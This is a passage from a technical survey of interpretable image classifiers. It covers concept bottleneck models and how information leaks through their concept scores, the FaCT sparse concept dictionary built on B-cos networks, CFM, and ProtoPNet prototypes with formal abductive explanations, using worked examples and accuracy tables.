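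Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, keep human labels but represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. The vector can hold much more information than whether the concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this extra information can make the models less interpretable than plain concept bottleneck models.

Label-free bottlenecks get their concepts from a language model, which lists the features that people would use to recognise each class. CLIP scores the training pictures for each feature, and a new layer learns to reproduce those scores from the network's activations. The lists can include concepts that no picture could show, such as "warm to the touch", which De Santis and colleagues found among the concepts generated for skin lesions.

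Discover-then-Name (DN-CBM) finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. Rao and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and name each dictionary entry with the closest match in CLIP's embedding space from a list of 20,000 common English words. They then train a sparse linear head for each task on the same dictionary. The names depend on the word list. Two entries were both named "bridge", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When "bridge" was removed from the list, they were named "prague" and "lisbon". *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds a filter in which a language model gives low scores to concepts that are not visible or that only describe the background.

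Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, add locations to the concept scores. They draw a red circle around each of 49 points in a training picture, one at a time, to make CLIP focus on that region. For each circle, they record how well each concept fits. Their model, SALF-CBM, learns to produce a map for every concept and pools each map into a single score for the classifier. In one test picture, the model misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter, and the maps showed mainly street-sign concepts at the lights. Raising the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" only in that region corrected the prediction.

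M-CBM takes its concepts from the network it is meant to replace. De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on that network's activations, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 names the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary and labels up to about 1,000 pictures for each. A new layer then learns the concepts from those labels. The method doesn't use the dictionary entries directly because a name is only a hypothesis about what an entry represents. As a result, the explanations describe the new model rather than the original network.

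Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, aim for a smaller library. They start from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and add one concept at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for what the current set misses in an unrestricted model's output. During training they randomly cut off the end of the list, so the classifier learns to predict from the first few concepts alone and can then stop as soon as it is confident. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a picture of a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. These explanations are short but carry no guarantee, since the unused concepts could have changed the prediction.

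### What the restriction costs

The table compares these models with an unrestricted classifier on the same backbone, the network that supplies the activations. The figures for post-hoc and label-free models are those listed by Benou and Riklin Raviv. CBM-Suite is a label-free design from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* by Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), who train its classifier partly to imitate an unrestricted one.

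| Dataset | Model | Backbone | Concepts | Bottleneck | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Joint bottleneck, 2020 | Inception-v3 | 112 | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| | Concept embeddings, 2022 | ResNet-18 | 112 | 76.9% | – |
| | Post-hoc, 2023 | ResNet-18 | – | 59.6% | 76.7% |
| | Label-free, 2023 | ResNet-18 | – | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| | SALF-CBM, 2025 | ResNet-18 | 370 | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| | M-CBM, 2026 | ResNet-18 | 278 | 73.7% | 76.7% |
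| | CBM-Suite, 2026 | ResNet-18 | – | 86.7% | – |
| ImageNet | Label-free, 2023 | ResNet-50 | – | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| | DN-CBM, 2024 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | – | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| | SALF-CBM, 2025 | ResNet-50 | 4,741 | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| | M-CBM, 2026 | ResNet-50 | 2,648 | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| | CBM-Suite, 2026 | Perception Encoder | – | 81.6% | – |
| Scenes (Places365) | DN-CBM, 2024 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | – | 55.1% | 55.1% |
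| | SALF-CBM, 2025 | ResNet-50 | 2,544 | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| | CBM-Suite, 2026 | Perception Encoder | – | 54.6% | – |
| Skin lesions | M-CBM, 2026 | ResNet-50 | 73 | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| News topics | AnyBottle, 2026 | Gemma | 94 | 90.4% | 90.5% |

By these figures, concept bottleneck models now lose almost no accuracy. When Benou and Riklin Raviv let every concept contribute to every class, SALF-CBM beat the original network, with 76.3% on ImageNet and 49.4% on Places365. Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and came within 0.4 points of the unrestricted model.

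Much of the variation in accuracy between models comes from the backbone. Tapli and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes by replacing a ResNet with the newer Perception Encoder. The bottleneck's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 96.1%, and that of an unrestricted linear classifier rose from 91.3% to 96.6%. CBM-Suite has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the 2025 and 2026 models in the table, but LaBo, a text-based bottleneck from 2023, already had a reported accuracy of 84.0%. On birds, CBM-Suite's accuracy is ten points higher than other researchers get from an unrestricted ResNet-18. This suggests that its backbone was stronger, so the result is poor evidence that the bottleneck itself helps.

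The loss of accuracy also depends on how many concepts each decision may use. The M-CBM figures are for models in which about five concepts account for at least 95% of a class score, and these models are 3 to 7 points less accurate than the unrestricted networks. Under the same limit, De Santis and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 60.2% for DN-CBM on ImageNet with the ViT backbone, and 58.1% for a label-free bottleneck on birds. Among the models they compared at this limit, M-CBM was the most accurate on all three datasets.

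Showing only the top five concepts of a model trained without a limit on concepts per class can't replace such a limit, because the remaining concepts also affect its predictions. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and set the rest to zero. This changed 49% of a label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of those of their own model, which they had trained with an average of five concepts per class.

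### How a score can carry more than its name

High accuracy would show that the concepts are enough to predict the class only if each score contained information about its concept alone. Researchers use the term "leakage" when a score also contains other information that helps predict the class.

Suppose a model distinguishes crows from ravens using a single concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept is useless for the task. But suppose g gives every crow a score of 0.95 and every raven 0.85. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The classifier can still separate the birds perfectly with this rule:

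margin for crow = 100·(black wings) − 90

Crows get a margin of 5 and ravens −5. The explanation for every correct answer would be black wings, but the birds differ only in their scores, 0.95 and 0.85, and no named concept describes that difference. If someone confirms that a raven's wings are black and corrects its score to 1, the margin rises to 10 and the prediction changes from raven to crow.

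*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage using mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept's score Ĉ leaks if it reveals more about the class Y than the concept's true value C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

If crows and ravens are equally common, the score provides one bit of information about which of the two the bird is, while the true value provides none. A score can also leak information about other concepts, for example when the score for wing colour is more informative about the beak than the true wing colour is.

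### Bottlenecks made of meaningless words

Leakage can also occur when the names have nothing to do with the task. Take a layer with two activations, m for mane and s for stripes, and an unrestricted classifier whose margin for lion is 3m − 2s. Now insert a bottleneck with two meaningless concepts, "aqueduct" = m + s and "verdict" = m − s. A new classifier can recover the old margin exactly:

0.5·aqueduct + 2.5·verdict = 0.5(m + s) + 2.5(m − s) = 3m − 2s

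For a picture with m = 0.9 and s = 0.1, "aqueduct" is 1.0 and "verdict" is 0.8. They contribute 0.5 and 2.0, which add up to the original margin of 2.5. The explanation would be that the model predicts a lion mainly because of "verdict".

This works because both steps are linear, and two linear steps in a row amount to a single one. Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. If a layer has d activations and a bottleneck has k concepts with random weights, the average squared error in approximating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

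λₘₐₓ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

Here λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added, and once there are as many concepts as activations, any set of names is sufficient. Many bottlenecks in the table have hundreds or thousands of concepts, and a ResNet-18 has 512 activations in its last layer.

Experiments show that a bottleneck can be accurate even when its concepts are irrelevant to the classes. Tapli and colleagues trained two linear bottlenecks on 100 ImageNet classes, one with random strings of letters as concepts and the other with words from an article on Roman law. Both were more than 85% accurate, about the same as bottlenecks with relevant concepts. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), 64 random concepts were enough for 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes.

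These controls show that accuracy cannot distinguish a good library from a bad one unless something else limits the flow of information. They don't prove that the concepts in the best models are meaningless.

### Attempts to stop the leak

One remedy is to make the step from activations to concepts non-linear, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. When Tapli and colleagues did this, replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the 100 ImageNet classes, but the model was still right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. *Concept Flow Models* instead arranges the concepts in a tree of smaller decisions, which lowered accuracy with 64 random concepts from 90% to 75%.

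Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. At an NEC of 5, a bottleneck with random concepts reached 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 73.2% for their own model, VLG-CBM. The limit was less effective against random concepts on birds, where they reached 68.9%, behind VLG-CBM's 75.8% but far ahead of the 53.5% for a label-free bottleneck with named concepts.

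Even VLG-CBM's lead on birds may not be due to its concepts. Its training labels come from an object detector that searches each picture only for concepts assigned to that picture's class. A label that appears only on pictures of one species is almost a label for the species, whatever the word. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words and still got nearly the accuracy of an unrestricted network, with only one or two concepts per prediction. When they labelled concepts without regard to class, VLG-CBM's accuracy with real concepts was 69.1% at about five concepts per prediction.

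De Santis and colleagues also use a different count, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). It is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions, ignoring signs, make up 95% of the total, averaged over pictures and classes. Unlike NEC, NCC can stay low when a class draws on many concepts, as long as each picture needs only a few. On birds, M-CBM was more accurate than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate from 10 upwards.

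A low NCC does not guarantee that the few concepts making up 95% of the total determine the prediction, because in a close decision the remaining 5% could change it. NCC can also count more concepts than necessary. In the lion-or-tiger example, it counts mane, fur and grass to reach 95%, although the mane alone was a sufficient reason.

Another approach is to round every score to yes or no before the classifier receives it. This would solve the crow-and-raven problem, since both birds would score 1. But several yes-or-no answers together can still identify a class. Eight answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, and the bird models have 112 answers.

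*Measuring What Matters* (2026) quantifies leakage directly by calculating how much more information about the class the predicted concepts carry than their true values do. Leakage was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. An energy-based variant scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the picture and not from its concepts. A score near zero is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts from the concepts.

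### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined CUB, the standard benchmark. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up its noisy labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every picture of a crow gets that label, even if the wings aren't visible. The cleaned labels agree with the original judgements of individual pictures only about 82% of the time, yet bottlenecks match the cleaned labels about 95% of the time. They can do this only by recognising the species and inferring its usual attributes, although the explanation implies that they identify the species from its attributes.

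Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original attribute labels, without any pictures. The best identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Trained on the same labels, a joint bottleneck reached 58.2% and a concept embedding model 67.5%. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because only one crowd worker labelled each picture and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses, but a gap of 20 to 30 points still needs an explanation.

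For concept embeddings, part of the gap comes from information that the user never sees. A new linear classifier that received only the displayed concept scores was right 52.2% of the time, 15 points below the model itself. For the joint bottleneck, the difference was only one point, so the extra information in that model was mostly in the scores. Rounding them to yes or no lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%. With the cleaned labels, rounding lowered it only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

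To find out how the information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each score could depend on. They used the cleaned labels and again trained a linear classifier on the finished scores.

| Each concept score depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
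| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell by 29 points but concept accuracy by only five, so most of the extra information seems to come from outside the area where a person would look for the attribute. The comparison isn't exact, because the patch-based networks differ from the ResNet in other ways. Joint training, like a wider view, made the scores better at identifying species. With 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

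Small patches don't ensure that a score depends on the right part of the bird either. With the cleaned labels, the most influential patch was near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The model often used the head to predict the body's colour, since the head is a good clue to the species. With the original labels for each picture, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

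Saralajew and colleagues accept some leakage because a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need other information to be accurate. However, users must be able to tell when a score reflects its concept. The researchers tested this by blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such as the wing for "striped wing". In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

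## A sparse concept dictionary inside the network: FaCT

A network can predict from concepts alone even if nobody has chosen or named the concepts beforehand. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a learned dictionary of thousands of concepts into an image classifier, so that everything after that layer depends only on those concepts. It also builds the classifier from layers whose arithmetic can be traced exactly. Each logit then splits into contributions from concepts, and each concept's activation into contributions from pixels.

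### A dictionary larger than the layer

The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few concept vectors. The dictionary can contain many more concepts than the layer has units. With K concepts, the two steps are

u = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̆ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K

The encoder gives each concept a coefficient, and ReLU replaces negative coefficients with zero. The decoder then multiplies each concept vector v by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts W, b and the concept vectors to bring x̆ as close as possible to x. To describe x with few concepts, some autoencoders penalise large coefficients during training. FaCT uses the TopK variant, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

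For example, take the two-unit layer that represented a mane as (1, 0), a wheel as (0, 1) and snow as (0.7, 0.7). Suppose the dictionary contains these three vectors, the encoder multiplies x by each, and k is 1.

| Activation | Mane | Wheel | Snow | Concept kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Mane | (1, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | Snow | (0.69, 0.69) |
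| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Snow | (0.98, 0.98) |

The dictionary separates snow from a mane, which the first unit alone could not do. But if the third activation came from a mane next to a wheel, the description "snow" is wrong even though the reconstruction is almost perfect. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the right concepts.

### Layers that act as a weighted sum

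The other ingredient is a type of layer that Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced in *B-cos Networks*. An ordinary unit multiplies its input by its weights, which gives w·x = ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A B-cos unit rescales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and computes

B-cos(x) = |cos θ|^(B−1) · (ŵ·x)

The number B is fixed before training. With B = 1 the unit is linear, and a larger B reduces the output for inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. The output cannot exceed the length of x, and equals it only when x and ŵ point the same way. Böhle and colleagues train the network to produce large logits for the correct classes, which pushes the weights to align with patterns in the pictures.

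Suppose B is 2, x is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0). Then ŵ·x is 3 and cos θ is 3/5, so the output is 0.6 · 3 = 1.8. A linear unit with weights (0.6, 0) would give the same output. Every B-cos unit is equivalent to a linear unit in this way, but with weights that depend on the input. If aⱼ is the input to layer j, a stack of L layers therefore collapses into one matrix:

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) · … · W̃₂(a₂) · W̃₁(x) · x = W̃(x) · x

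Multiplying each pixel value by its weight in this matrix gives contributions that add up exactly to the logit. Unlike Integrated Gradients, this method needs no baseline. With only red, green and blue channels, a pixel with value zero would contribute nothing, which would put dark regions at a disadvantage, so the network also receives 1 minus each channel, making six in total.

Ordinary ReLU networks also act linearly on each input, apart from constant terms. Böhle and colleagues note that the resulting weights are hard for people to interpret and do poorly in tests of explanations. B-cos weights look like the patterns they respond to because they align with the inputs.

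However, the contributions don't show what would happen if the input changed. In the example above, the second input value, 4, has weight 0, so it contributes nothing. But if it were 0, the input would be (3, 0), which aligns exactly with ŵ, and the output would rise from 1.8 to 3. Contributions that sum exactly to the output therefore don't give a sufficient reason for it, since changing a part that contributes nothing can still change the output.

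### Deriving the two sums

FaCT starts from a trained B-cos network, leaves its parameters unchanged and inserts a sparse autoencoder after one layer. Let F_p be that layer's activation vector at position p. The encoder gives concept k the coefficient U_pk there, and the decoder reconstructs the vector as F̆_p = Σₖ U_pk vₖ. The rest of the network receives only the reconstruction. For a given picture, these later layers amount to a weight vector w_p at each position for the class in question, so

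logit = Σ_p w_p · F̆_p = Σ_p w_p · (Σₖ U_pk vₖ) = Σₖ [Σ_p U_pk (w_p · vₖ)]

The expression in square brackets is the contribution of concept k. Here is an invented example with two positions, a mane vector of (2, 1, 0) and a grass vector of (0, 1, 2):

| Position | Mane coefficient | Grass coefficient | Reconstruction | Weights for lion | From mane | From grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 6 | 0 |
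| 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 1 | −1 |

Mane contributes 7 and grass −1, and the logit is 6.

The second sum traces a concept back to the pixels. FaCT's encoder has no constant b, so a coefficient that survives TopK is simply eₖ·F_p, where eₖ is the encoder's weight vector for concept k. The layers before the dictionary are also B-cos layers, so F_p = M_p I, where I lists the pixel values and M_p is a matrix that depends on the picture. If m_pk is 1 where the encoder keeps the concept and 0 elsewhere, the concept's total activation is

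Σ_p U_pk = Σ_p m_pk (eₖ · M_p I) = Σᵢ [Σ_p m_pk (eₖᵀM_p)ᵢ] Iᵢ

The expression in square brackets is the weight of pixel value i. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed the constant from the encoder because it would have left part of the activation that could not be attributed to any pixel.

The same algebra gives how much a concept in one layer's dictionary contributes to a concept in a later layer's dictionary. For a picture of a school bus, an early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of a later wheel concept's activation, and an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

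FaCT discards whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so neither sum has a residual, unlike in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. But the sums explain FaCT, not the original B-cos network.

### A basketball picture classified as volleyball

FaCT misclassified a picture of a basketball game as volleyball, with a logit of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball. The ordinary B-cos heat maps did not make clear why. Because all classes share one dictionary, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could compare how the same concepts contributed to the two logits. They selected six of the two classes' leading concepts. Four, which they interpreted as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs, contributed to both logits. Of the other two, one contributed only to volleyball and one only to basketball.

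They also tried automatic naming, which matches each concept to the common English word whose activations in CLIP are most similar. They chose the best of three suggestions for each concept and got "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". A user who saw only the word "flexible" would probably not think of limbs.

CRAFT, which finds separate concepts for each class, produced a floor concept for basketball and a similar one for volleyball but didn't link them. A shared dictionary makes such overlaps visible. However, the shared concepts explain why both logits were high better than they explain why volleyball's was higher. Subtracting each concept's contribution to basketball from its contribution to volleyball would give differences that add up to volleyball's lead of 0.7. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead report each contribution as a percentage of the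 logit's positive contributions. Subtracting these percentages wouldn't break down the lead, because the two classes have different totals.

The six concepts also leave out most of the evidence, accounting on average for only about 35% of a logit's positive contributions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' slides give six percentages for each of two logits, and these add up to 70.1 out of a possible 200.

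### Accuracy with a dictionary in the way

The researchers tested FaCT on ImageNet with B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and allowed 8, 16 or 32 to be active at each position. For one early transformer layer, they also tried allowing 64, because lower limits made the network too inaccurate.

Accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks, whichever main layer held the dictionary. On the bird dataset CUB, a smaller ResNet with at most 2,048 concepts lost less than 1%. The dictionary also adds little computing time. DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds to process ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures with the dictionary, and 104 seconds without it.

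These losses do not include any accuracy lost by switching to B-cos layers. Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos networks perform similarly to standard ones on ImageNet. An appendix to *FaCT* compares all three kinds of network, using standard networks trained under comparable conditions, except for DenseNet-121, where no standard version trained with the same modern procedure was available.

### Does a concept respond to the same thing each time?

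Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose the C²-score to measure whether a concept is consistent across pictures. It uses features from the vision model DINOv2 instead of human labels for object parts, which omit many of FaCT's concepts, such as grass or a ship's mast.

1. For each picture I that activates concept k, average the DINOv2 features over all pixels, weighted by the concept's heat map. The result is a vector Eₖ(I).
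2. Compute the cosine similarity of these vectors for every pair of pictures, and average the similarities with weights S that reflect how strongly each picture activates the concept.
3. Subtract the result for an artificial concept with random heat maps.

For one concept, this gives

Σ_{I≠J} Sₖ(I) · Sₖ(J) · cos(Eₖ(I), Eₖ(J)) − random baseline

A method's score is the average over its concepts. In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the same B-cos network. In the third of DenseNet's four blocks, the dictionary raised the score from 0.11 to 0.39. Both methods use exact B-cos heat maps, so the improvement comes from the dictionary.

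FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT and Concept Relevance Propagation, but those comparisons are less even. Both older methods ran on standard networks, and CRAFT's heat maps were enlarged from a coarse grid. The baseline also differs, from almost zero across all of ImageNet to an average of 0.40 within a single class, because pictures of the same class resemble each other. A perfectly consistent CRAFT concept would therefore score only about 0.60 on average, while a shared concept could score almost 1.

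The score uses only the 5% of pictures that activate a concept most, with a minimum of ten where possible. Like the labels in Network Dissection, it therefore covers only strong responses.

In a user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten pictures that most activated a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. The sample contained 200 FaCT concepts and 60 B-cos channels from DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Participants rated the FaCT concepts much higher in both layers. For the late concepts, every participant's ratings correlated positively with the consistency measure, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38.

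Some participants saw heat maps along with the pictures, and others saw the same concepts without them. For early concepts, heat maps raised the ratings by about half a point on average. One concept for upward curves went from 1.8 to 4.3. But the published comparison covers concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without heat maps. Some of those averages will have been low by chance, so a second group would probably have given higher ratings even without heat maps. Participants who saw heat maps found the concepts easier to interpret, but the study didn't test whether they understood the network's decisions better, since it didn't ask them to predict its output.

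### Deleting concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's concept contributions on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They deleted concepts from most to least important and measured how quickly the predicted class's logit and the overall accuracy fell. Ordering the concepts by FaCT's contributions made both fall faster than ordering them by gradients or by Sobol indices, the measure CRAFT uses. The advantage was largest in early layers.

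Contributions need not match the effects of deletion, so this result does not follow from the algebra and is evidence that the ranking is useful. The comparison with Sobol indices is less convincing. Estimating them for thousands of concepts takes so much computation that the researchers could use only four of CRAFT's sampling designs, instead of its usual 32, and even then each picture needed more than 32,000 passes through the network.

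In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts was active in every picture and contributed to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. An ordinary autoencoder can store this average in its constants. FaCT removes the constants to make the pixel sum exact, which may have encouraged such concepts. However, the researchers had also seen such concepts in ordinary autoencoders in early experiments.

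They dealt with the problem in two ways. When several trained dictionaries performed about equally well, they chose one with fewer concepts that were almost always active or never active. They also repeated the deletion test but kept the always-active concepts in place. The collapse disappeared, and FaCT's ranking still did better than the others. But the always-active concepts remain in the model and in its explanations, where they can account for part of the logit without reflecting anything specific to the picture.

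### How long an exact explanation is

The limit of 8, 16 or 32 active concepts applies to each position, so a whole picture can have more. For a picture of the usual size, the last block of ResNet-50 has 49 positions, and with 16 concepts at each, up to 784 different concepts can be active. The second block has 784 positions, and with 32 concepts at each, all 8,192 concepts in the dictionary could be active at once. The actual numbers are lower because neighbouring positions often share concepts.

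Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that more accurate models used more active concepts per picture. Earlier layers also needed more concepts than later ones for the same accuracy. The researchers argue that a user needs far fewer concepts to understand one logit, and they count how many cover 80% of the positive contributions to that logit.

That shorter list can still leave out contributions that decide the prediction. Suppose the positive contributions to a logit add up to 10 and the negative ones to −7, so the logit is 3. A list that covers 80% of the positive total leaves out the remaining 2 and all of the negative contributions.

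Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that simplifying a model's computation to make it interpretable inevitably makes the explanation less faithful. FaCT avoids this trade-off when the user reads the whole sum, but not when the explanation shows only the top few concepts.

Some concepts in the sum may also mean nothing to a person. Participants gave some concepts low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model without such concepts could be as accurate.

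The dictionary is also not the only possible one. Concept vectors from DenseNet dictionaries with different limits on active concepts had an average similarity of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in the last. Both values are better than the roughly 0.5 that Fel and colleagues found for TopK autoencoders on DINOv2. But FaCT's autoencoders don't subtract the average activation, so FaCT's similarities may be inflated in the way Brzozowski and Chung described.

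### One dictionary for several tasks

FaCT's dictionary is shared by all classes of one classifier. Discover-then-Name's dictionary can be used for several classification tasks, but it describes each image as a whole. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, originally called Insight, whose dictionary applies to individual patches of an image, so it can also be used for segmentation and captioning. The dictionary has 8,192 concepts, of which an average of 12 are active per patch. Its input activations come from CLIP and are first smoothed across similar patches using DINO, another vision model.

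CFM uses a Matryoshka autoencoder. Training requires the first group of concepts to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on. This encourages early groups to learn broad concepts and later ones to add detail. Wittenmayer and colleagues then look for pairs in which one concept is nearly always active on the patches where the other is. This can make "ship" the parent of "sailboat". A detailed concept's vector may not be enough to find a good name, so the method adds the parents' vectors to it before searching for the closest phrase in CLIP.

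| Task | CFM | Comparison without the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 78.9% | 80.2% (linear classifier on CLIP) |
| Places365 classification | 55.4% | 55.1% (linear classifier on CLIP) |
| Segmentation, average overlap on eight benchmarks | 41.3% | 41.4% (CLIP-DINOiser) |

The dictionary reduces accuracy only slightly in each of these tasks. For captioning, Wittenmayer and colleagues connected it to a small language model and got results similar to those with the original CLIP activations.

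In tests with about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 concepts, larger dictionaries gave more accurate classification but lower C²-scores. In a user study of about 1,000 concepts, participants rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent.

CFM's explanations are less exact than FaCT's because CLIP is not a B-cos network, so a concept's activation can't be split exactly into contributions from pixels. CFM's heat maps show the patches where a concept is active, but by the last layer of a vision transformer, each patch can contain information from anywhere in the picture. CFM's linear classifier does still give a sum over concepts. In segmentation, each patch's reconstructed vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors, so the patch's match with a word such as "boat" can also be split among the concepts.

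The captions can't be written as an exact sum over concepts either, because the dictionary's output passes through a language model. Users can still intervene on a concept to see how it affects the caption. In one example, Wittenmayer and colleagues suppressed the "cake" concept, and the new caption no longer mentioned the cake but still mentioned the drink.

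## When a few prototypes do not settle the prediction: abductive latent explanations

A concept library can also consist of examples. A prototype network stores small pieces of training pictures, called prototypes, and classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match them. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Its predictions are explained by the best matches, for example that a bird is a woodpecker because its head looks like the woodpecker's head in a prototype. People can inspect these matches by eye, but a few good ones may not determine the class. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) calculate how many matches would guarantee it.

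### How ProtoPNet matches parts

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a photograph of a bird into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 activations for each patch. A prototype is a vector of the same length. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero. The prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any of the 49 patches. A linear head then turns the activations into logits. With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, the head receives 2,000 activations.

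Training has three stages, which can be repeated.

1. Train the layers and the prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong predictions, this stage pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a prototype of its own species and pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The head's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species.
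2. Replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training picture of the same species, so that people can look at the picture it came from.
3. Adjust the head's weights, pushing those between prototypes and other species towards zero.

The concepts therefore come from training, and nobody names them. In one test picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a stored head with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing matched a stored wing with a similarity of 4.392. Heat maps show where the matches are in the picture.

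The restriction has little effect on accuracy. On cropped bird pictures, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone (78.0% against 81.5% with ResNet-152), and with VGG-16 it was more accurate (76.1% against 74.6%). Chen and colleagues stress that, unlike post-hoc explanations, the matches the network displays are ones it uses to make its prediction. But the prediction depends on all 2,000 activations, not only the few that a user sees.

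### Two penguins with the same beak

Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using four patches and five prototypes. The prototypes are named only for the reader's convenience, since prototypes in a real ProtoPNet have no names.

| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
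|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity to patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity to patch 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Similarity to patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| **Activation (highest)** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **8** | **2** |
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The scores are

emperor = 10·1 + 10·3 + 7·1 = 47

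royal = 5·1 + 10·8 + 15·2 = 115

so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the explanation shows only the best match, the reason is a royal beak with an activation of 8. This also implies that no other prototype had an activation above 8.

A second picture has activations [6, 7, 1, 8, 2]. The best match is again the royal beak at 8, so the explanation is the same. But the emperor score is 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, while the royal score is still 115, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The royal beak contributed to the first prediction but was not a sufficient reason for it.

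### Bounding what the explanation leaves out

An abductive latent explanation is a sufficient reason stated in terms of a layer's activations instead of pixels. It is a set E of facts about a picture v, such as the activation of one prototype or the similarity between one patch and one prototype. These facts imply a condition φ, and every picture x that meets the condition must get the same prediction c as v:

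φ_E(f(x), f(v)) ⇒ κ(x) = c

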